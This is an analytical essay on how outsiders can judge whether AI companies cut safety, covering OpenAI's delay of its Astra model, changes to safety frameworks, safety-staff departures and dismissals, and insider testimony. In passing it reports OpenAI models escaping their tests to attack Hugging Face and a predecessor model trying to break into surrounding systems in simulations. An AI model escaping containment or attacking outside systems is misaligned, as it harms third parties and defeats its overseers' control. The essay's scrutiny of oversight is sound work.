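Delays are some of the best evidence that a safety process still works, because they cost the company money. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. A model at this level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet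 stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release.

The Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part, had already caused a separate delay. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It then held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

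All this happened within two months of the merger of safety and research, and during the dispute over whether the Preparedness team still existed. That is some evidence that the merger wasn't a disguised cut to safety, but it can't show that the new structure works better than the old one. OpenAI had never had a model this good at hacking, so no earlier release is comparable to Astra. OpenAI also hadn't announced a release date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was.

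Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is also debatable. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It formally rated Astra Critical only on 1 September, in the same statement in which it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI can say that it never developed a model it had rated Critical without the right safeguards, though a sceptic can reply that it delayed the rating until the safeguards were ready. The company had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but in mid-August it was still promising the update.

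Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of whether a model can be tricked into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they cover only two models, but a company that was neglecting safety would be less likely to get such results, or to build the simulation at all.

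Since its rewrite, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the pause on 30 November 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed the language implying that it would pause, so anyone who had predicted its behaviour from that change alone would have been wrong, at least so far. The pause was less than a week old in early December, so nobody could yet tell how much it would cost the company.

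### When looser rules reflect better knowledge

Companies wrote their first safety frameworks before they had models that could do most of the things the frameworks describe. Some of the rules were bound to be wrong, and correcting a bad rule may mean loosening it. Outsiders need a way to tell whether a company loosened a rule because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

A reorganisation is more likely to be sound if the company can point to a specific problem with the old rule and predict what will improve without it. Anthropic did this in 2024, when it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. It blamed the short interval for rushed work. If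 the short interval was the cause, the tests after 2024 should have used those techniques, and outside testers should have found fewer abilities that Anthropic had missed. If the tests became rarer but no better, the explanation was wrong.

It also helps to check whether any of the changes make the rules stricter. New knowledge should sometimes reveal that a rule was too weak, so a company's discoveries would be hard to believe if they always reduced its work. Anthropic has tightened some rules, for example by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports. OpenAI added self-improvement to the risks it tracks.

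Anthropic's timing is more awkward. In May 2025, the same month it first activated one of its security standards, it narrowed that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That explanation is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier.

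The same thing happened with automated research. The old policy set a threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, and required a written case that the company had dealt with the resulting risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold but this was becoming hard to show with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

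The timing fits a company avoiding an expensive duty, but it also fits a company discovering that a threshold is badly defined, which tends to happen when a model gets close to it. Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's arguments for the rewrite. Crossing a threshold triggered expensive duties, so the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. This is a good argument for changing the policy, but it is also a reason to doubt the judgement about Opus 4.6.

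Anthropic's handling of Opus 4.6 is more informative. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the work people gave it, although it judged that the old rule didn't yet require one. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor. If it keeps publishing equally detailed reports as its models improve, the loss of the old threshold will matter much less.

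## What departures show and what they cannot

Outsiders usually hear about departures long before they hear about changes to tests, because people announce that they are leaving and journalists notice. The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). AGI safety means finding ways to stop a future artificial general intelligence from causing a catastrophe.

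### Whether 14 departures out of 30 is unusual

Kokotajlo described a steady loss during 2024, so his count covers about eight months. Suppose 15% of staff leave in an ordinary year. The number expected to leave a group of 30 in eight months is then:

*expected departures = 30 × (1 − 0.85^(8/12)) ≈ 3*

The actual number was about 14. A group would have to lose about 61% of its people a year to shrink that fast.

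The 15% is only an assumption, and a young AI company may well lose people faster. Obsolete made a rough check using four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Miles Brundage, who later led AGI Readiness, co-wrote. Of the 29 authors who worked at OpenAI at the time, only five were still there in October 2024. At that rate of loss, roughly 30% a year, about 6 of Kokotajlo's 30 would have left. But this baseline may be too high, because the 29 include founders of Anthropic, who reportedly left OpenAI after trying to push out Sam Altman over safety concerns. Anthropic disputes that account, but if the account is right, some of the turnover in the baseline had the same kind of cause as the exits of 2024.

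So the losses were unusual by either standard. Kokotajlo's figures are one former employee's round numbers, but the conclusion holds unless he was badly wrong. If the true figures were 35 and 22, 13 people would have left, when fewer than 4 departures would be expected at a 15% yearly rate.

The count is a poorer guide to how much safety work OpenAI was doing, because it covers only the original 30 and not anyone hired since. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. People disagree about whether OpenAI needed this work. Goldman reports that researchers such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, thought the danger from AGI was overhyped. Someone who agrees with LeCun could believe that ChatGPT was just as safe without the 14. But Goldman points out that some of the best ways of controlling today's models, such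 as stopping them from writing malware, came from people working on AGI safety.

Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it. The departures had "not been like a coordinated thing," he told Goldman, and he thought people were giving up one by one.

### Colleagues who follow each other out

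If each of the 30 independently had a 10% chance of leaving in those eight months, the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 3 million. That chance is much higher if friends leave together, so the departures don't by themselves prove that something terrible happened. Suppose the 30 people belonged to six groups of five friends, and each group had a 10% chance of leaving together and otherwise stayed. The expected number of departures would still be 3, but the chance of losing at least 14 people would be about 1 in 60.

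Colleagues can leave for the same reason without planning it together. OpenAI's safety staff had all been through Altman's brief removal in November 2023, and many had seen both leaders of the Superalignment team resign in May 2024. Some may have left because they thought the people arguing for safety had lost, others because their manager had gone or a friend had found them a job elsewhere. Fourteen departures could therefore have only two or three causes, and the count can't show whether a cut to safety was one of them.

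### How far a departure should move a judgement

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's reorganisation is a cover for cutting safety. Soon after the reorganisation, the head of safety leaves. If that happens in 60% of cuts and 40% of honest reorganisations, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and the outsider's estimate rises to 60%. The 40% is high because even a sensible reorganisation tends to leave somebody with a worse job.

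Now suppose the departing head says the company skipped a particular test, and has documents to prove it. If this happens in 20% of cuts and 2% of honest reorganisations, the ratio is 10, and the same starting belief rises to 91%. Most cuts in this example produce no such claim, but it is strong evidence when it appears because it would be rare if the company had done nothing wrong.

Silence is weak evidence that a company isn't cutting safety. On the same invented numbers, the chance of hearing no such claim is 80% if the company is cutting safety and 98% if it isn't. The ratio is about 0.82, which lowers a 50% belief that the company is cutting safety to only 45%. People who have seen a cut may keep quiet because they own shares, need a reference or have signed an exit agreement that limits criticism.

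A common mistake is to multiply the ratio again for each person who leaves. Five departures at 1.5 each would give 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise a 50% belief to 88%. But once the head has gone, the deputies are more likely to follow whether or not the company is cutting safety. The right calculation takes this into account:

*ratio for two departures = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first*

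If each of four deputies has an 80% chance of following the head out when the reorganisation is a cover for cuts and a 75% chance otherwise, each of their departures has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07. All five departures together then have a ratio of about 1.9, which raises the belief in a cut to 66% instead of 88%. A later departure deserves more weight if it brings new information, for example when someone from another office who hardly knew the head describes the same missing test.

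News coverage encourages this kind of double counting because each article about an exit lists the earlier ones. In July 2026, Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Each name added to the list makes the comparison seem more apt, even if several of those people left for the same reason or for reasons unrelated to safety.

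### What OpenAI's safety leaders have said

After Johannes Heidecke's exit, Business Insider listed eight leaders who had left OpenAI's safety work. The Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed the list in *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026).

| Leaver | Safety role | Left OpenAI | What they said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | May 2024 | Praised the company's progress |
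| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | May 2024 | Accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety |
| Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish |
| Lilian Weng | Led safety systems | November 2024 | Praised the company's work |
| Andrea Vallone | Led research on sensitive conversations | Late 2025 | Did not criticise the company |
| Aleksander Madry | Led Preparedness until 2024 | May 2026 | No reason reported |
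| Joshua Achiam | Led Mission Alignment until February 2026 | July 2026 | Had no single reason |
| Johannes Heidecke | Led safety systems | Announced July 2026 | No statement in the days after the news |

Only Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety as he left. The other seven may have had worries they kept to themselves, but the list alone is no reason to think so.

Where people went is slightly more revealing. Leike and Vallone both joined Anthropic to work on alignment, so they still wanted to do safety work at a company that builds powerful models, but not at OpenAI. They may have thought Anthropic took the work more seriously. They may also have liked the pay, or the many former OpenAI colleagues already there.

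Madry's entry shows how misleading a departure date can be. By the time he resigned, he had long since moved to research on how models reason. OpenAI had removed him from his safety role in July 2024, almost two years earlier. Obsolete says that the company gave his safety duties to another team and, in effect, made them a lower priority. An outsider looking for harm to the safety process should therefore start with the summer of 2024.

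### Other reasons to leave

People leave AI companies for many reasons that don't involve a cut to safety, as departures from non-safety jobs show. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years at Google to found a start-up with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. A co-leader of the Gemini team had already gone to a rival. Safety researchers have similar opportunities. Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and Weng helped found Thinking Machines Lab. People who can test models can often build them too, so a rival may offer them the salary of a model developer.

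Others leave or take time off because they are ill or exhausted. Fidji Simo, who was in charge of bringing OpenAI's technology to users, took medical leave in April 2026 when a chronic illness returned. In a memo quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), she said she had put off tests and new treatments to stay focused on the job. She stepped down in July. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took a sabbatical in August 2024 and called it his "first time to relax since cofounding OpenAI nine years ago", as Fortune (2024) reported. A count of departures that month might have included him, but by 2026 he was running OpenAI's product teams.

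Some employees leave because they disagree with what the company is doing. Several Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over an April 2026 deal that lets the US military use Google's technology. They had a moral objection to a customer, so their resignations are little evidence of whether Google tests its models properly. If a safety researcher resigned over the same deal, a newspaper could accurately report that a safety researcher had quit in protest, even though the protest was not about testing.

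A reorganisation can also make people leave by lowering their status. A safety leader who now has another manager above them may leave even if they think the new structure is better for safety. This is the main reason outsiders can learn so little from a departure soon after a reorganisation.

### Miles Brundage and AGI Readiness

Some work is easier to do outside an AI company, which is the main theme of Brundage's *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. He had been advising OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it published, that he could no longer write about everything he thought important. He accepted that a company needs some limits on publishing, and had helped write OpenAI's, but he felt they had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased about the industry,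 and he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they should do. He couldn't say which of these reasons mattered most.

His post is much more a warning about AI in general than a complaint that OpenAI was cutting safety. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", which sounded like an accusation, but he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being unprepared now is different from being on course to be unprepared when AGI arrives. He was also pleased that OpenAI was investing more in its safety culture.

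Obsolete suggested that Brundage had a reason to be polite if he thought OpenAI was careless but could still improve, because harsh criticism might discourage other careful people from joining. Obsolete also quoted a commenter who doubted that an adviser would ever run out of advice and concluded that the executives had stopped listening. Both ideas are possible, and Obsolete accepted that Brundage might really have had few complaints. But the first idea treats a friendly letter as evidence against OpenAI, and an angry letter would be evidence against it too, so nothing Brundage wrote could have counted in the company's favour. A friendly letter is more likely from someone who is fairly content, so it should make an outsider a little less suspicious.

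His complaint about publishing is more useful evidence than his departure. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had told Goldman about a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI risks, and about the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff. Two former employees, one of them otherwise friendly to the company, thus described a similar restriction. Their accounts are decent evidence that OpenAI had become stricter about what its staff could publish, but not evidence about which tests the company ran.

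What happened to the AGI Readiness team's work is also easier to investigate than Brundage's motives. Apart from the economists, its staff went to other teams, and Brundage was working with Achiam to transfer some projects to the new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI disbanded that team 16 months later. A journalist could ask which projects moved to Mission Alignment, whether they continued after it was disbanded, and who is responsible for them now.

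### Achiam, Heidecke and a departure from Anthropic

When Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving after nearly nine years, he said he had been thinking about it for a long time and no particular event had prompted it. He wrote that the whole world now knew what AI could do, and that it seemed possible to pursue OpenAI's mission from outside a leading laboratory.

吕 (2026) gives a harsher account in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 吕 describes Achiam's last job, chief futurist, as having little substance, and says that he lost the right to review new products before launch when he took it in February. 吕 doesn't give a source for this, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Mission Alignment as a support function. But if Achiam did have that right, losing it would matter far more to the safety process than his resignation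 five months later, and OpenAI should be able to say who has it now.

Other details make a bitter exit less likely. Two months earlier, Achiam had testified for OpenAI in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老* (2026). Colleagues had given him a golden donkey, which was shown in court, after Musk called him a jackass in 2018 when he warned that racing to build AGI would sacrifice safety. 智东西 also reports that he would have a short handover with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI to lead its Strategic Futures team. So some of Achiam's work may have continued even though OpenAI named no new chief futurist.

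Heidecke is a harder case because he gave no public reason when the news broke. OpenAI said he had decided to leave while it was bringing safety closer to research, which explains the timing but not the motive. He may have opposed the merger, disliked having a new boss, or already had another job in mind. Zeff (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that same week and admitted that the model showed more concerning behaviour than earlier ones. Zeff reports no link between this and Heidecke's departure, and a company trying to hide a safety problem would have been less likely to publish it. Until Heidecke gives a reason, a ratio close to the 1.5 in the example is reasonable for his departure.

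Anthropic has lost safety leaders too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and published his farewell letter. He wrote that the world was in danger from several connected crises, not only from AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is for people to act on their values, including himself and others at Anthropic, and that he hoped to study poetry. He didn't accuse Anthropic of dropping any particular test or rule, though the letter is easy to read as a protest because Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy about two weeks later. His remark about values is a reason to ask what pressures he had in mind, but it can't by itself support a conclusion about the policy.

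### Safety exits beside other exits

Departures from a safety team are less suspicious when senior people are also leaving the rest of the company, as many were at OpenAI in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), three executives announced their exits in April: Bill Peebles, who ran the video app Sora, Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, and Srinivas Narayanan, a technology chief for business products. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June, five months after rejoining the company. Simo left in July, and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left in August. Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* that almost all of those women had gone within two years.

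That makes seven senior exits from other work. There were five from safety work: Madry, Achiam, Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. We can't tell much from either total without knowing how many senior posts there were. If OpenAI had 10 senior safety posts and 35 others, it lost half of its safety leaders and a fifth of the rest. If it had 15 and 21, it lost a third of each group. Madry and Achiam had also both given up their safety roles before they resigned, so the safety exits could be counted as three instead of five.

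The comparison still makes it less likely that OpenAI was singling out safety leaders, because turnover at the top was high. But OpenAI could also have used the general clear-out that one of Axios' sources described to remove a safety leader who kept objecting to launches, and outsiders would have trouble telling that exit from the others.

Lazarus (2026) reported in *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* that OpenAI had a permanent successor ready when Dresser left. It gave Heidecke's job to an interim head while it searched for a permanent one. A critic might take this difference as a sign that OpenAI cares more about revenue than safety, but it could equally mean that OpenAI had planned Dresser's exit and not Heidecke's, which would be slight evidence that nobody pushed Heidecke out. The length of the search would be more informative, because an interim leader may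 find it harder to stand up to an executive who could soon choose the permanent one.

Bakalar's exit is easy to overlook in a total count of departures. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes her as reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. If so, her resignation left OpenAI with nobody doing that job full-time, whereas 16 people remained after the 14 departures in Kokotajlo's count.

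### When hardly anyone leaves

A company can weaken its safety process without losing anyone. A count of resignations would not have shown the end of Mission Alignment, because OpenAI moved the staff to other teams, as Platformer reported. Nor would it have shown that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of Preparedness, became an intern on a healthcare team in 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity", but did not specify a role.

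Money can keep unhappy people in their jobs. Staff at OpenAI who own shares have a good reason to stay until its stock market listing lets them sell. So turnover might be low before the listing and high afterwards, even if nothing changed in the company's testing.

Turnover can also be low after most of the critics have left. Suppose 14 people leave a team of 30 in one year, and only 1 of the remaining 16 leaves in the next. Turnover falls from 47% to about 6%, and the company can truthfully say that its safety team is more settled than before. That could be because conditions improved, or because everyone who would have objected has gone.

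### Figures that would settle more

Kokotajlo's estimate remains useful because it gave both the number who left and the size of the group. In 2026, public discussion of safety staff leaving OpenAI still relied mostly on lists of well-known names. A company could easily do better by publishing how many people each safety team had at the start of the year and how many joined, resigned, were dismissed or moved to other work. The same figures for its research teams would show whether safety was losing people unusually fast. All these figures should cover at least two years before a reorganisation, since people may start to leave as soon as they hear rumours of one.

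Replacements matter as much as exits. Suppose two safety teams of 30 each lose 6 people in a year, so both have a turnover of 20%. One team fills each post in two months and the other takes nine:

*work lost to vacancies = people who leave × months to fill each post*

The quicker team loses 12 person-months of work and the slower one loses 54, which is 15% of a full team's yearly work. The slower team might have to drop a round of tests even though no executive decided to cut safety. Ordinary departures can harm the safety process this way, whatever made people leave.

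Besides time, the company loses experience when people leave, and their seniority would show how much. If the 6 people who left had each worked there for five years and their 6 replacements are new, the team has lost 30 years of experience with the company's models while its headcount stays the same. Companies could publish all these figures without naming anyone, though figures for a one-person team might still identify that person.

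## Testimony from insiders and dismissed staff

Until companies publish figures like these, outsiders depend heavily on what current and former staff tell them. The most useful testimony is a specific claim backed by documents, but most insiders offer something vaguer, and some are mistaken.

### What makes an insider worth believing

Insiders are good witnesses only to what they were in a position to see. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", as Goldman and Kahn reported. Yet Scott Aaronson, who worked on Leike's team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the resignation shocked him and others. Both accounts can be true, because a team leader argues with executives in meetings that the rest of the team doesn't attend. Leike was the better witness to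 what those executives wanted, and Aaronson's surprise is hardly evidence against him.

A specific claim is more useful than a general one, mainly because somebody can check it. Agreement between witnesses is also stronger evidence when their claims are specific. Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests, and two former testers who haven't spoken to each other both say that it skipped the one for nerve agents. If both made up the story and chose a test at random, they would name the same one only 1 time in 20. People making up a story would probably choose a frightening test, so the true chance is higher, but it is still far lower than the chance that two unhappy people would both call the culture bad. If the second tester had read an interview with the first, their agreement would add almost no evidence.

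People who sacrifice something to speak out are more likely to be sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose count of leavers appeared earlier, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024 even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. That is hard to explain as spite or a wish for attention. But the sacrifice shows only that he believed what he said about the company, and people have made sacrifices this large for beliefs that were mistaken.

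Notes an insider took at the time are usually better evidence than later memories, as are a company's own records. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker based its April 2026 investigation of OpenAI partly on memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever and more than 200 pages of Dario Amodei's notes. The magazine argued that OpenAI had given up its founding commitment to safety under commercial pressure.

Even so, Sutskever and Amodei each chose what to write down. Sutskever was trying to persuade OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman, so he had little reason to include anything in Altman's favour. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, though he took his notes before Anthropic existed. He also left OpenAI in 2020, so his notes can't show why it reorganised its safety teams from 2024 onwards.

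### What can distort an honest account

The most obvious problem with this testimony is that someone who has just lost a job, or an argument, will tend to interpret the company's behaviour in the worst way. But people with grievances are also the most willing to talk, and a company that really was cutting safety would create a lot of them. It therefore makes sense to rely more on a resentful witness's account of which tests stopped than on their guesses about the company's motives.

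A witness's limited knowledge can be hard to notice, because the witness may be calm and fair but still wrong. A tester who sees the budget for biological tests fall by half may not know that the company has hired an outside laboratory to run them. Insiders can also be wrongly reassured. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content under the leadership that critics were attacking. But most of them didn't work on safety, and staff in other roles, such as sales, know little about whether the company still tests for dangers such as nerve agents.

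A new employer can also bias a former employee's testimony. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024, and Anthropic gains when customers and researchers think OpenAI is careless. However, a safety researcher who had lost faith in OpenAI would naturally look for work at a rival, so the criticism may have led to the new job rather than the reverse.

Confidentiality agreements remove the most useful parts of testimony. A former employee may know exactly which test the company skipped but be allowed to say only that safety has become less of a priority. Outsiders then discount the complaint because it is vague. Vagueness is still a weakness, but it counts less against people who have signed away the right to give details.

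### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, within days of Leike's resignation, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, the provision should not have been in the documents, and he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company papers, signed by him, that contained similar powers. He may have signed them without reading that part, which executives do fairly often, but either way staff had good reason to take the threat seriously.

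OpenAI abandoned the terms within about a week of the first report. It told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless the company had made the same promise to them. It also said it was removing such terms from its standard exit papers. Outsiders don't know how many people had mutual agreements. Everyone who left still had to protect OpenAI's confidential information.

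The release didn't settle the matter for current employees. In June 2024, former employees including Kokotajlo and William Saunders published an open letter asking AI companies for more openness and better protection for people who raise concerns. Several current OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI insiders warn of a reckless race for dominance*. They may have feared for their jobs, or just not wanted their names in the press.

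The agreements make a lack of criticism in older farewell statements less reassuring. Suppose that, without an agreement, 30% of people leaving a company that is cutting safety would criticise it, compared with 5% of people leaving one that isn't. If a leaver says nothing critical, the likelihood ratio for the company cutting safety is 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. If an agreement silences nine in ten of those critics at either company, the ratio becomes 0.97 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.97, so the silence provides almost no reassurance.

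Praise is slightly different, because a promise not to criticise a company doesn't oblige anyone to compliment it. Goldman and Kahn reported that Sutskever, on leaving, predicted that OpenAI's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", when he could have said less. But he was a co-founder with a large financial interest in OpenAI, and his goodbye doesn't cancel out Leike's complaint from the same week.

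### What Jan Leike and David Robinson said

Leike's most quoted remark, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", is hard to check because no single record would show what a company cares about most. In the same series of posts, he said his team had been "struggling for compute", which is much easier to check because OpenAI either had or hadn't turned down the team's requests for computing power.

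The six people who later spoke to Kahn agreed with Leike about this and described the refused requests. They were not fully independent of him, since some may have worked for him and all could have read his posts. But they added details about quarterly budgets that he had not given. His accusation is probably the best-supported one that anyone leaving OpenAI's safety teams has made.

Others have sometimes overstated Leike's testimony. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously, and added that "Leike has said as much." Leike had said that safety was losing out to products, which can happen at a company that still worries about catastrophes, but not enough to delay a launch.

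David Robinson resigned more than two years later. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

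Robinson mainly criticised a method that OpenAI openly defends and calls iterative deployment. The company releases models, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson called this trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its models from escaping their tests and attacking Hugging Face.

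| Claim | Type | What would help an outsider check it |
|---|---|---|
| Leike: safety took second place to products | Culture | A list of occasions when safety work and a launch date conflicted, and which one won |
| Leike: his team lacked computing power | Procedure | The team's requests and the executives' replies |
| Robinson: OpenAI rushes between launches | Culture | The number of days between the last test results and each launch |
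| Robinson: OpenAI didn't contain its models during tests | Procedure | OpenAI's own report on the attack, which confirms it |

Robinson's claim about a specific failure is certainly true, but OpenAI had already admitted it, so his repeating it shouldn't change anyone's judgement. He does add an opinion about the cause, and he had compared the testers' findings with OpenAI's public statements 12 times. He could add much more by saying how often results arrived too late to affect a launch, or whether managers asked him to soften a finding.

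In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the journalist Josh Marshall considered how far to trust Robinson, who is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 doubting both the enthusiasts and the people predicting disaster, and came to think he couldn't rule out the disaster. A witness who changes his mind after seeing the evidence is more persuasive than one who held the same opinion from the start. But Marshall suspected that nobody can spend three years at a company without absorbing some of its assumptions, and OpenAI's staff constantly hear that their models are about to become extraordinarily powerful.

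OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also shelved the launch of a new Astra model that week because it had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. The shelved launch is good evidence that the final check could still stop a product, but it doesn't refute Robinson's argument that a careful company would have several layers of protection before that check.

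Leike and Robinson agree about the culture, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be, because Robinson was at OpenAI when Leike left and must have known what Leike said. Still, Robinson watched the company for two more years before reaching a similar conclusion, and he could have quietly taken another job instead of speaking out.

### Staff who wouldn't give their names

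In August 2026, Wired interviewed unnamed OpenAI staff about the Hugging Face attack. Readers of such interviews can't tell whether a source ran the tests or heard about them secondhand, or whether two sources are close friends. The journalist usually can, so readers are partly trusting the journalist's judgement. Anonymity also makes speaking less risky, which draws in both frightened people with important information and people who want to damage a colleague.

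Wired reported that the alignment teams were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the escapes came to light. This is more useful than a general complaint because it includes a time, which an outsider could compare with the dates on which people changed jobs. If the handovers began with the merger in July, they can't explain why a warning from late May never reached the people who needed it, though they could still explain a slow response afterwards. Wired's sources were anonymous, but readers don't have to rely on them alone, because OpenAI published its own account of the events on 26 August and commissioned a separate one from METR.

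### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It told her it had found a pattern of misconduct that included several violations. On 9 October it said publicly that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over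 AI risks* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers had published a four-page letter the day before, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The Information, a news site, had published an article on how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The researchers denied leaking concerns about this to the site, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

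Each of them then gave a separate account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason she was given concerned her access to an executive's email. She said the company had granted it for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT hadn't finished doing so. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

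OpenAI's explanation has stayed the same since 1 October, which counts in its favour, but it is too general for outsiders to test. A company can have a legitimate reason to withhold details, since publishing an employee's misconduct could be unfair to the employee or reveal the very information it wants to protect. The researchers have a similar problem. Korbak can't prove that his messages to METR were harmless by publishing them, because that might be a real breach of confidence.

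Wang's account is the easiest to check. If she asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a dated request. Finding it would support her explanation of why she still had access, though it wouldn't show whether she had used it improperly. Balesni's claim about motive is much harder to check, and nobody has suggested that he was present when executives made the decision.

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people to leave under suspicious circumstances. In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had removed anything sensitive from a document about preparing for AGI before sharing it with outside researchers for comments, and that he had previously angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that the memo had led to his dismissal. A critic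 could see both cases as OpenAI punishing safety staff for talking to outsiders, while the company's defenders could see it as enforcing a strict rule consistently. It would help to know how OpenAI treated staff outside safety who broke the same rule, but the company hasn't said whether there were any.

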